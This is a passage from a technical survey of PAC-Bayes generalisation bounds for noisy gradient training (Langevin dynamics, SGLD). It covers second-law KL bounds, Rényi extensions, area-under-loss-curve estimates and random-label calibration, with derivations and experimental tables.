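Mustafi and Mukherjee (2026), in *On the Stability of Spherical Hellinger-Kantorovich Flows*, avoid that problem by changing the dynamics. Their *birth–death* Langevin dynamics removes probability where the current density is too high relative to the target and adds it where the density is too low. Probability can then move between valleys without crossing the ridge. Suppose two runs have the same start and their potentials $V=\beta L_S+\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and $V'$ differ by at most $\omega$ everywhere. On a compact domain without boundary, their densities satisfy

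$$\Big|\ln\frac{\rho_t(w)}{\rho_t'(w)}\Big|\le2\omega+e^{-t/\beta}(R_0+R_0')\qquad\text{for every }w,$$

where $R_0$ and $R_0'$ are the ranges of the log ratio between the starting density and each target. The bound contains neither the dimension nor a log-Sobolev constant. It also covers KL and every Rényi divergence.

If the training loss lies between 0 and 1, $\beta=100$, $n=50{,}000$ and training starts from the prior, then $\omega$ is at most 0.002 and the two ranges are at most 100 each. By $t=1{,}100$, the bound on the log ratio is 0.007, which limits the gap to 0.004. Using the guaranteed log-Sobolev constant would have required a time of order $10^{45}$. The bound is loose early in training, since it starts at up to 200 even though the two runs are identical at that point. The larger obstacle is that the rate of adding and removing probability depends on $\rho_t$, which can't be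 determined from a single training run. Approximating $\rho_t$ would require training many networks side by side.

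## Bounds from a known stationary distribution

For non-convex losses, the bounds that level off depend on a log-Sobolev constant that can be exponentially small in $\beta$. Harel and colleagues avoid this constant. Langevin dynamics with matched weight decay has a known stationary distribution, the Gibbs posterior, and training never moves the weights' distribution further from it, so their bound does not depend on how fast training converges.

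### The second law

Suppose that, for given data, every training step applies the same random rule to the current weights. Let $\mu$ be a stationary distribution of this process. A step leaves $\mu$ as it was, so by the data processing inequality it cannot move $\rho_t$ further from $\mu$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{t+1}\|\mu)\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\mu).$$

The inequality also holds over any time interval in continuous time, and for Rényi divergence of every order. In 1994 the information theorist Thomas Cover described the inequality as a form of the second law of thermodynamics, because when $\mu$ is uniform the KL divergence is a constant minus the entropy of $\rho_t$, so entropy never decreases. The inequality does not require the process to converge to $\mu$, and if there are several stationary distributions, it holds for each.

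### From the stationary distribution back to the prior

A generalisation bound needs the divergence from the prior $\pi$, not from $\mu$. Suppose $\mu=e^{-\Psi}\pi/Z$ for some function $\Psi\ge0$, called the *potential*. For Langevin dynamics with matched weight decay, $\Psi=\beta L_S$. The log ratio of $\mu$ to $\pi$ is $-\Psi-\ln Z$, and the normalising constant $Z$ is an integral over all possible weights, which we can't compute for a neural network. But it cancels if we add the KL divergences in the two directions:

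$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Psi]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Psi].$$

The same cancellation works at any time during training. If training starts from the prior, the second law gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\mu)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}\Big[\ln\frac\mu\pi\Big]\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}\Big[\ln\frac\mu\pi\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Psi]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[\Psi].$$

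For Langevin dynamics this becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)\le\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[L_S]\big)\le\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S].$$

The KL divergence is therefore at most $\beta$ times the fall in the average training loss since the start of training. If training starts from another distribution $\rho_0$, the bound gains a term $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\|\pi)$, and the initial loss is averaged over $\rho_0$.

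The proof requires $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ to be finite. Harel and colleagues show by a counterexample that a small $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$ is not enough, and the mango shopper gives a similar one. The shopper tosses a fair coin and starts with either "every mango is good" or "every mango is bad". The rule "every mango is bad" never changes. The rule "every mango is good" becomes the memorising rule after one step, which accepts only exact matches of good mangoes already tasted, and "every mango is bad" after two. The stationary distribution puts all its weight on "every mango is bad", so its KL divergence from the starting distribution is $\ln 2$. But after one step the shopper has the memorising rule with probability 1/2, and the average gap is 0.25 however many mangoes the shopper has tasted. The reverse divergence is infinite because the stationary distribution gives "every mango is good"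 probability zero.

This example also shows why the initial and stationary distributions must be close to the same prior. Here neither depends on the data, so each has zero divergence from its own valid prior, but the shopper still memorises the sample at steps in between.

### The bound on the gap

Putting the KL limit into the PAC-Bayes theorem gives, for an evaluation loss between 0 and 1 and at any fixed time $t$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data,

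$$R(\rho_t)-\hat R_S(\rho_t)\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S]+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The general theorem and abstract in Harel and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 paper have $n$ in the denominator of the bound, but the corollary for Langevin dynamics has $2n$. Both results use PAC-Bayes theorems that have $2n$, so the general theorem's bound is larger than necessary by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

The proof of the version with $2n$ chooses the PAC-Bayes parameter $\lambda$ after seeing the KL divergence. This is harmless if we fix a limit on the initial loss in advance. Otherwise $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ should replace $\ln(1/\delta)$, which adds only about 6 to the numerator at $n=50{,}000$. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) restates the bound with $2n$ and $\ln(n/\delta)$, which is also valid.

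For example, a binary classifier that gives both labels probability 1/2 has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln2\approx0.69$. With this initial loss, $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the limits are:

| $\beta$ | Limit on the gap (square root) | Limit on the risk at zero training error (inverted) |
|---|---|---|
| $n/100$ | 0.059 | 0.007 |
| $n/10$ | 0.19 | 0.067 |
| $n/2$ | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| $n$ | 0.59 | 0.50 |

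At $\beta=n$ both forms are vacuous for balanced binary labels. A better starting point can't help much, because a network whose initial output is equally likely to be $f$ or $-f$ has an average cross-entropy of at least $\ln2$. The square-root limit is therefore below 1/2 only for $\beta<0.72n$. With $k$ classes and uniform initial predictions, the initial loss is $\ln k$, so at $\beta=n/10$ the limit on the gap is 0.34 for 10 classes and 0.59 for 1,000.

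These limits hardly depend on the labels, so they also hold for coin-flip labels. At $\beta=n/10$, the training error on coin-flip labels is therefore at least about 0.31, regardless of network size or training time. The formula passes the random-label test because the noise prevents memorisation, and the difference between real and random labels appears in the training error.

The infinite-order version covers a single trained model. The log ratio of $\rho_t$ to $\mu$ never exceeds its largest starting value, $\sup\Psi+\ln Z$, and the log ratio of $\mu$ to $\pi$ is at most $-\ln Z$. Adding them gives $D_\infty(\rho_t\|\pi)\le\beta\sup L_S$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the data and the training run,

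$$R(W_t)-\hat R_S(W_t)\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta\sup L_S+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the training loss never exceeds 1, this limit is 0.22 at $\beta=n/10$. Cross-entropy is unbounded under a Gaussian prior, so the bound is usually infinite. In a bounded domain, the supremum of the loss is finite but can grow with the size of the network.

### Comparison with the decay bound

In the earlier one-parameter problem, the average initial loss is 1. At $\beta=100$, once training has converged, the second law bounds the KL divergence by 99.5 and the decay bound gives 50, while the exact value is 2.30. The second-law bound exceeds the exact value by exactly the amount the divergence from $\mu$ has fallen during training, here 97.2.

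In a neural network the comparison should go the other way. The decay bound uses squared gradient norms, which tend to grow with the number of parameters. The initial loss of a wide network with standard initialisation doesn't grow this way, because the network's outputs are roughly Gaussian with a variance that doesn't depend on the width. The initial loss is also easy to estimate before training by evaluating some random weights on the training set.

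### Experiments

Harel and colleagues trained networks with SGLD on two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives errors and bounds in per cent. The last column is the training error plus the bound on the gap, with $\delta=0.01$.

| Data set | $\beta/n$ | Training error | Test error | Bound on the gap | Bound on the test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
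| MNIST | 0.03 | 10.74 | 11.61 | 10.5 | 21.2 |
| | 0.15 | 4.97 | 4.94 | 23.4 | 28.3 |
| | 0.4 | 2.81 | 3.58 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| | 1 | 1.62 | 2.78 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 9.99 | 10.87 | 11.7 | 21.7 |
| | 0.15 | 7.65 | 8.03 | 26.1 | 33.8 |
| | 0.4 | 6.35 | 7.22 | 42.7 | 49.0 |
| | 1 | 5.25 | 6.75 | 67.5 | 72.7 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 4.41 | 6.70 | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| | 0.15 | 2.51 | 4.45 | 22.8 | 25.3 |
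| | 0.4 | 1.82 | 3.74 | 37.2 | 39.1 |
| | 1 | 1.24 | 3.42 | 58.9 | 60.1 |

On all three data sets, the bounds on the test error are below 50% at $\beta=0.4n$ and above 50% at $0.7n$. The measured gaps are at most about 3 points, so the bounds on the gap are usually ten or more times too large. The bound is closest to the test error on SVHN at $\beta=0.01n$, where the bound is 13.4% and the test error is 10.3%. But the strong noise at this setting makes the test error three times that of the best run.

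The inverted form would help. For MNIST at $\beta=0.15n$, it lowers the bound on the test error from 28% to about 22%.

Moderate noise reduced accuracy only slightly. On Fashion-MNIST, the test error was 6.75% both without noise and at $\beta=n$. On MNIST, it was 2.29% without noise. On SVHN, it stayed between 3.4% and 3.8% as $\beta$ rose from $0.4n$ to $2n$, while the training error halved.

In a fourth task the input is 70 bits and the label is the parity of three of them. Networks with $\beta$ between $1.5n$ and $12n$ generalised better than those with $\beta\ge n^2$, which overfitted. Harel and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds for some of the parity runs. But with an initial loss of $\ln2$, the bound on the gap is already 0.72 at $\beta=1.5n$, so it doesn't explain why noise helped in that range.

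Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover any of these runs, because it assumes continuous time and a twice-differentiable loss, while the experiments used step sizes of 0.01 or 0.05 and ReLU networks.

### Matching weight decay to the initialisation

The argument requires weight decay, or a bounded domain with reflecting walls, chosen so that the stationary distribution without data equals the initial distribution. Harel and colleagues argue that this restriction does not explain the generalisation by itself, because the required weight decay is tiny. For a layer with 256 inputs and initial variance 1/256, it is about 0.005 at $\beta=50{,}000$, and they saw no significant effect from it at practical training times. They also prove that ReLU networks of constant depth, with weights limited to the usual initial scale, can fit any labels on $m$ points using only order $m$ parameters. The restricted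 class therefore still contains networks that memorise, and a classical bound over the whole class would fail.

A mismatch between the initial distribution and the prior adds the KL divergence between them to the bound. If the initial variance is half the prior's, this adds 0.097 nats per weight. The total is only 97 nats for a layer of 1,000 weights but the earlier 159,000 for the whole Inception network, so a loose match is tolerable in a small layer but not across the whole network. The paper's lemma gives the formula for Gaussians with the two variances swapped, but a footnote has it right. The lemma also gives the KL divergence for the single-model bound, which needs the infinite-order divergence instead. In this example, the infinite-order divergence is 0.35 nats per weight.

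Langevin dynamics has no stationary probability distribution without weight decay or walls that confine the parameters. Harel and colleagues argue that a bound that holds at all times needs a constraint of this kind, because an expressive network without one would probably fit random labels eventually.

### Knowing the stationary distribution

Ordinary SGD noise differs between directions and may be absent in some. We rarely know SGD's stationary distribution, which may also lie on a lower-dimensional surface, making its KL divergence from any smooth prior infinite. SGLD has a similar problem because, with finite steps, its stationary distribution is generally not exactly the Gibbs posterior. One remedy is a Metropolis–Hastings test, which accepts or rejects each step at random with probabilities chosen to make the Gibbs posterior exactly stationary.

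The method covers some noise that depends on the weights. In a bounded domain, let the noise variance be proportional to $(L_S+a)/\beta$ for a constant $a>0$. The potential is then $(\beta+1)\ln(1+L_S/a)$. With $a=0.1$ and an initial loss of $\ln2$, the KL divergence is at most about $2.1\beta$. Near zero loss, this process has about the same noise variance as ordinary Langevin dynamics at inverse temperature $10\beta$, for which the bound would be $6.9\beta$.

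The inequality requires the rule to stay the same throughout training, but we can handle a cooling schedule by applying it separately to each stage, if we adjust the weight decay so that the prior stays the same. Suppose that the average training loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10 at $\beta=n/10$, and then to 0.02 at $\beta=n$. Each drop in loss is multiplied by the $\beta$ at which it happens, so the KL divergence is at most $0.1n\times0.59+n\times0.08\approx0.14n$, which limits the gap to 0.26. Training at $\beta=n$ from the start and reaching the same loss would give a limit of 0.58.

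### Noise of order 1/n

A useful bound needs $\beta$ to be at most of order $n$. Harel and colleagues defend this requirement by saying that Bayesian methods commonly use values of $\beta$ in this range. They also say that all earlier bounds for Langevin dynamics and SGLD needed the same restriction, which is too strong, since the bound of Haghifam and colleagues was non-vacuous for a short MNIST run with $\beta$ well above $n$.

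They also calculate that, in linear regression with $d$ parameters, the noise adds about $d/(2\beta)$ to the training loss after convergence and, when $d$ is much smaller than $n$, about the same to the population loss. With $d=100$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\beta=n/10$, this is 0.01, while label noise of variance 1 contributes 0.5. So when $d\ll\beta\ll n$, the bound is small and the noise adds little to the loss.

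This reply doesn't apply to overparametrised models. When there are more parameters than examples, the data can constrain up to $n$ directions, so the noise could add up to $n/(2\beta)$ to the training loss, which is 5 at $\beta=n/10$. For neural networks, the evidence that this much noise is tolerable comes from the small experiments above.

### Rényi divergence of any order

Tsipory and colleagues extend the second-law bound to Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$. A short derivation uses $\mu/\pi\le1/Z$, which holds because $\Psi\ge0$. It follows that $D_\alpha(\rho_t\|\pi)\le D_\alpha(\rho_t\|\mu)-\ln Z$. By the second law, $D_\alpha(\rho_t\|\mu)$ is at most $D_\alpha(\pi\|\mu)$, and $Z$ cancels again:

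$$D_\alpha(\rho_t\|\pi)\le\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{(\alpha-1)\beta L_S}\big].$$

Tsipory and colleagues' version amounts to the same formula with $2(\alpha-1)$ in both places, which is valid but never smaller. The right side tends to $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S]$ as $\alpha$ tends to 1, and to $\beta\sup L_S$ as $\alpha$ tends to infinity.

Rényi orders just above 1 avoid the infinite supremum. Suppose the initial loss is Gaussian across random initialisations, with mean $\ln2$ and standard deviation 0.05. With $n=50{,}000$, $\beta=n/10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the best order is about 1.01, and the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.20 for a single trained model, compared with 0.19 for the average over runs.

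Tsipory and colleagues use the extension to prove that training converges. Their proof depends on the *neural tangent kernel*, the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs on different training examples. As long as its smallest eigenvalue stays well above zero, gradient descent reduces the squared loss at an exponential rate. Many earlier proofs protected this eigenvalue by keeping the weights close to their starting point. Tsipory and colleagues instead show that a small eigenvalue is extremely unlikely at initialisation, and then carry this over to time $t$ with Hölder's inequality. For any event $E$ about the weights,

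$$\Pr(W_t\in E)\le\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{2(\alpha-1)\beta L_S}\big]\Big)^{\frac{1}{2\alpha}}\,\pi(E)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}.$$

Taking $\alpha-1$ of order $1/\beta$ keeps the first factor bounded. The exponent of $\pi(E)$ is then also of order $1/\beta$, so the event stays rare during training if its initial probability is far below $e^{-\beta}$. Wider networks make a small eigenvalue less likely, and meeting this condition requires a width above $\beta n$, up to logarithmic factors.

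The average training loss then falls exponentially to a floor, at a rate that doesn't depend on $\beta$. For one hidden layer with standard parameterisation, the floor is of order $n/\beta$, so a small loss requires $\beta$ well above $n$ and a width above order $n^2$. Ignoring constants, that width is 2.5 billion units for 50,000 examples. For deeper networks, the proof requires $\beta$ above order $n^2$ and a width above order $n^3$. Proofs for training without noise require less width, of order $n^{5/3}$ for one hidden layer and $n^2$ for deeper networks.

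At these temperatures the generalisation bound is vacuous. Tsipory and colleagues argue that no convergence theorem this general could hold with $\beta$ growing more slowly than $n$. Their theorem allows any bounded labels, including random ones. If training always reached a small loss at such a $\beta$, where the bound on the gap tends to zero, the network would have to predict random labels on new data, which is impossible. A guarantee of both a small training loss and a small gap therefore needs either an assumption about the labels or a measurement of how easily the network fits them. Maurer and colleagues use training errors at high temperature as this measurement and get sharper bounds at low temperature.

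## Predicting low-noise generalisation from high-noise training loss

The second-law bound is about the same for true and random labels, so it is vacuous for both once $\beta$ exceeds about $n$. The final training error is close to zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them either. But at high noise, true labels are much easier to fit than random ones, and Maurer and colleagues use this difference to derive a bound for low noise.

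### The area under the loss curve

Let $m(\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim G_\gamma}[L_S(w)]$ be the mean training loss of the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature $\gamma$. Its normalising constant is $Z_\gamma=\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{-\gamma L_S}]$, and differentiating the logarithm gives

$$-\frac{d}{d\gamma}\ln Z_\gamma=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S\,e^{-\gamma L_S}]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{-\gamma L_S}]}=m(\gamma).$$

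Since $Z_0=1$, integrating from 0 to $\beta$ gives

$$A_\beta:=-\ln Z_\beta=\int_0^\beta m(\gamma)\,d\gamma.$$

The log ratio of $G_\beta$ to the prior at $w$ is $-\beta L_S(w)-\ln Z_\beta$, so

$$\ln\frac{G_\beta(w)}{\pi(w)}=A_\beta-\beta L_S(w),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\|\pi)=\int_0^\beta\big(m(\gamma)-m(\beta)\big)\,d\gamma.$$

If we plot the mean training loss $m(\gamma)$ against inverse temperature $\gamma$ from 0 to $\beta$, the KL divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final height, $m(\beta)$. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the training loss under $G_\gamma$. The second-law bound for the Gibbs posterior, $\beta(m(0)-m(\beta))$, is the area of the rectangle that encloses this region. If most of the drop in loss happens while $\gamma$ is small compared with $\beta$, the KL divergence is a small part of the bound.

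The formula for the log ratio also gives a bound for a single draw from the Gibbs posterior, without using Rényi divergence. If the drawn model has zero training loss, its log ratio is exactly $A_\beta$.

### Two levels of training error

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the models under the prior have training error 0 and the rest have training error 1/2, and that the training loss is the error rate. Then

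$$A_\beta=-\ln\big(p+(1-p)e^{-\beta/2}\big),$$

which is close to the smaller of $\beta/2$ and $\ln(1/p)$. The curve stays near 1/2 until $\gamma=2\ln(1/p)$ and then drops to almost zero. From then on, the area stays at $\ln(1/p)$, however large $\beta$ becomes.

Take $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $p=e^{-100}$. The area levels off at 100, and the explicit bound $2(A_\beta+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta))/n$ on the risk is 0.022. The inverted bound is 0.011. For random labels take $p=2^{-n}$, which puts the drop at $\gamma\approx13{,}900$ and the final area at $n\ln2\approx6{,}930$. The table gives the inverted bounds for both cases, and the second-law bound for the first:

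| $\beta$ | $p=e^{-100}$: training error | Area bound | Second-law bound | $p=2^{-n}$: training error | Area bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.050 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 |

The value $2^{-n}$ applies beyond this example. Any fixed classifier matches $n$ coin flips with probability $2^{-n}$, so for every prior, the fraction of the prior that fits random labels perfectly averages $2^{-n}$ over the labels. By Markov's inequality, this fraction exceeds $2^{-n}/\delta$ on at most a fraction $\delta$ of label draws. The bound therefore can't fall much below 1/2 on random labels, as the random-label test requires.

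*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same condition in bits. A model that extracts at least $n$ bits from $n$ binary labels may have memorised them, but one that fits them with far fewer bits must have found some structure. In the example with $p=e^{-100}$, fitting 10,000 labels takes 144 bits.

Real training losses have more than two levels. If $p_\varepsilon$ is the prior probability of a training loss of at most $\varepsilon$, then $Z_\beta\ge p_\varepsilon e^{-\beta\varepsilon}$, so $A_\beta\le\ln(1/p_\varepsilon)+\beta\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$. The area is small if models with low training loss have a large enough prior probability. Maurer proves a related result for a single model, whose generalisation error decreases as the prior volume of all models with similar or smaller training error grows.

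Evidence on these volumes in neural networks is mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates how much of the weight space of binary networks has each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient-trained networks generalised better than randomly sampled networks that fit the data, but this advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. The prior volume may therefore explain more of the generalisation on large data sets than on small ones.

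With a smooth loss, the models with zero loss usually have prior probability zero, so the area keeps growing slowly as $\beta$ increases. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) uses Watanabe's result that $-\ln Z$ grows like a constant times $\ln n$ when $\beta$ is proportional to $n$. The constant is half the number of parameters in regular models, but it can be much smaller in overparametrised ones, where many directions in weight space leave the loss unchanged. Whether the bound is useful depends on this constant. For a regular model the size of Inception, each tenfold increase in $\beta$ would add about 1.9 million nats to $-\ln Z$, compared with only 230 if the constant were 100.

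### Estimating the area

To estimate the area, one can sample weights at increasing inverse temperatures $0=\beta_0<\beta_1<\dots<\beta_K=\beta$ and measure the training loss at each. The sum

$$\Gamma=\sum_{k=1}^K(\beta_k-\beta_{k-1})\,m(\beta_{k-1})$$

uses the loss at the left end of each interval, so it can only overestimate the area.

Before Maurer and colleagues, *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues, 2023) had used this integral to compute bounds at $\beta=n$. For a small network on MNIST, the bound was 0.176 and the test error was 0.069. The usual approximation, a posterior with independent Gaussian weights, gave a bound of 0.207 and a test error of 0.120. The 0.176 bound assumes that the sampler has converged and that thinning its output leaves independent samples. Ujváry and colleagues could not fully verify either assumption.

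They estimate the area with the trapezium rule, which is guaranteed to overestimate it only if the curve is convex. Their proof of convexity multiplies an inequality by a negative number without reversing it, and the curve is not convex in the two-level example. With $p=e^{-100}$ and measurements at $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=200$, the true area is 99.3, while the trapezium rule gives 75 and the left-endpoint sum gives 100.

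### Processes that converge to the Gibbs posterior

The second-law bound covers the whole training run, but it ignores any progress towards the Gibbs posterior. Let $\tau_t=\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|G_\beta)/\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|G_\beta)$ be the fraction of the initial divergence that remains at time $t$, for a run that starts from the prior. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)=\tau_t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|G_\beta)+A_\beta-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[L_S],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|G_\beta)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S]-A_\beta.$$

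Substituting the second equation into the first and dropping the last term, which can only lower the divergence, gives the interpolation result of Maurer and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)\le\tau_t\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S]+(1-\tau_t)\,A_\beta.$$

At $\tau_t=1$ this is the limit of Harel and colleagues, and it moves towards the area as the process converges. If $G_\beta$ satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $\kappa$, then $\tau_t\le e^{-2\kappa t/\beta}$ for Langevin dynamics.

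The area dominates the limit on the KL divergence only once the process is close to convergence. In the two-level example with $p=e^{-100}$ and $\beta=20{,}000$, the second-law limit is 10,000 and the area is 100, so $\tau_t$ must fall to about 1% before the limit on the KL divergence reaches 200. For a non-convex loss, the guaranteed $\kappa$ is exponentially small in $\beta$, so the theory doesn't ensure that the process gets this close to convergence within any realistic training time. Evidence that the area bound is useful in practice therefore has to come from measurements.

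### When the sampler is only approximate

With finite steps, SGLD produces some distribution $\nu$ near $G_\beta$, and its divergence from the prior is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|G_\beta)+A_\beta-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[L_S].$$

We can't measure the first term, and we know the area only through losses from other approximate samplers $\nu_k$. If these losses are at least as high as the Gibbs losses, $\Gamma$ still overestimates the area. Maurer and colleagues find this plausible for runs that start from an uninformative prior, since the loss always decreased along their runs. Otherwise, for a loss between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the shortfall to

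$$\sum_{k=1}^K(\beta_k-\beta_{k-1})\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_{k-1}\|G_{\beta_{k-1}})/2}.$$

This condition is hard to meet. At $\beta=64{,}000$, a divergence of 0.02 at every temperature allows a shortfall of 6,400, which is 80% of $n$ for 8,000 examples. Keeping the shortfall to 1% of $n$ requires divergences below about $3\times10^{-6}$. Maurer and colleagues also give a version for Lipschitz losses, but it omits the square root in Talagrand's inequality, so it understates the shortfall. Their guarantee for a single trained model requires either a bound on $D_\infty(\nu\|G_\beta)$, which nobody has for these samplers, or a KL divergence that is exponentially small in $n$.

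Vempala and Wibisono's result for full-batch Langevin steps bounds $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|G_\beta)$ after convergence by about $8\eta d\beta R^2/\kappa$ at large $\beta$, where $R$ bounds the curvature of the loss. When the loss is at most 1, the KL divergence between the Gibbs posteriors at $\beta$ and $2\beta$ is at most $\beta$. The bound on the sampler's error must be below $\beta$ to tell them apart, so $8\eta dR^2/\kappa<1$. For the smallest network in the experiments, with $d=392{,}500$ parameters, this requires a step size below $3\times10^{-7}$ if $R=\kappa=1$. Maurer and colleagues used step sizes of 0.005 and 0.01, at least 15,000 times larger.

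Even this calculation is generous. The prior has a standard deviation of 5, so its log-Sobolev constant is 0.04, and the guaranteed constant for the Gibbs posterior is far smaller. The result also assumes a bounded second derivative, which ReLU networks don't have.

### Experiments

Maurer and colleagues trained networks with SGLD on 8,000 examples of two-class MNIST and CIFAR-10, at $\beta=0$ and at values doubling from 500 to 64,000. They ended each run when a slow running average of the training loss stopped decreasing. On MNIST with true labels, the networks misclassified half of the training examples at $\beta=0$, 17% at $\beta=500$ and 10% at $\beta=1{,}000$. On CIFAR-10, training error fell less over these first values of $\beta$, and the gap at low noise was larger.

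The table gives the test errors and bounds for true labels. The factor in the third column rescales the estimated KL divergence before it enters the bound.

| Data | Network | Factor | Bound at $\beta=1{,}000$ | Test error at $\beta=64{,}000$ | Bound at $\beta=64{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 hidden layers of 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.177 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| | 3 hidden layers of 500 | 0.26 | 0.235 | 0.055 | 0.131 |
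| | LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 hidden layers of 1,500 | 0.89 | 0.291 | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| | 3 hidden layers of 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.364 | 0.178 | 0.281 |
| | VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.18 | 0.233 | 0.090 | 0.203 |

At $\beta=64{,}000$, eight times $n$, all six bounds are well below 1/2, while the second-law bound is vacuous. For random labels, the bounds stay at or above 1/2. On each data set, the bounds at $\beta=1{,}000$ rank the three networks in the same order as their test errors at $\beta=64{,}000$, so a short set of noisy runs might help to choose between architectures.

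They also compared their method with Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, who train a distribution over weights by minimising a training objective that penalises the KL divergence. Both use all 60,000 MNIST training images, ten classes and a prior that ignores the data:

| Method | Fully connected: test error | Bound | Convolutional: test error | Bound |
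|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, quadratic objective | 0.092 | 0.316 | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| Lambda objective | 0.073 | 0.328 | 0.040 | 0.220 |
| Classic objective | 0.141 | 0.330 | 0.087 | 0.228 |
| Objective with adjustable KL weight | 0.029 | 0.552 | 0.015 | 0.365 |
| Maurer and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.247 | 0.018 | 0.203 |

The last row has the lowest bounds and nearly the lowest test errors. But unlike Maurer and colleagues' bounds, those of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues are proved certificates, which hold with probability at least 0.965 over the data and the sampled weights. The comparison also leaves out priors learned from data. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior on half of the images and computed the certificate on the other half, the fully connected network had a certificate of 0.028 and a test error of 0.020.

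### Calibration against random labels

Maurer and colleagues call their rescaling a heuristic. They train the same network on the same inputs with random labels, using the same step size and temperatures, and estimate the KL divergence from the area in both cases. Call the estimates $\hat K$ for true labels and $\hat K_{\text{rand}}$ for random ones. With two classes, random labels have a population error of 1/2, so they find the smallest factor $r$ for which $r\hat K_{\text{rand}}$, in place of the KL divergence, gives an inverted bound of at least 1/2 at every temperature. The bound for true labels then uses $r\hat K$. The procedure needs no test data, but it assumes that the errors of SGLD affect both estimates in the same proportion:

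$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi)}{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_{\text{rand}}\|\pi)}=\frac{\hat K}{\hat K_{\text{rand}}}.$$

Even if this holds exactly, the result is not a certificate, because calibration uses a lower limit on the KL divergence in place of its actual value. The PAC-Bayes theorem shows only that, with high probability, the KL divergence on random labels is at least the value that brings the bound to 1/2.

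The two agree, apart from the logarithmic term, if the training loss is the error rate and the prior gives every labelling of the training inputs the same probability. The Gibbs posterior then gets each label wrong independently with probability $q=1/(1+e^{\beta/n})$, and the KL divergence between the distributions of predictions is exactly $n\,\mathrm{kl}(q\|\tfrac12)$. But the KL divergence between distributions of weights also includes changes that don't affect these predictions, so it can be much larger. If such changes make up a smaller share of the divergence for true labels than for random ones, $r\hat K$ could be too small for a valid bound.

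The smallest factors are the most suspect. Convolutional networks fitted the random labels relatively poorly, and a poor fit needs less KL divergence to bring the bound to 1/2. The required divergence is $0.08n$ at a training error of 0.3, compared with $0.69n$ at zero error. This lowers $r$, which also shrinks the estimate for true labels. If LeNet-5's training error was zero, removing its factor of 0.08 would raise the bound from 0.038 to as much as 0.37.

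Maurer and colleagues sketch a justification for the assumption in Bayesian linear regression. As $\beta$ grows, the part of the KL divergence that depends on the labels stays constant while the rest grows like $\ln\beta$, so both ratios in the assumption tend to 1. This limit is weak evidence for the cases where calibration is useful, because the divergence there is much smaller for true labels than for random ones.

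The empirical support is better. The factor was stable across ten random seeds, at $0.75\pm0.02$ on MNIST and $0.84\pm0.02$ on CIFAR-10, though this doesn't show that it is correct. The calibrated bounds exceeded the test error in every case tested, including networks trained on SVHN house numbers. They also exceeded the test errors of the same six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks when trained with plain SGD, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

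## Entropy flow for discrete training steps

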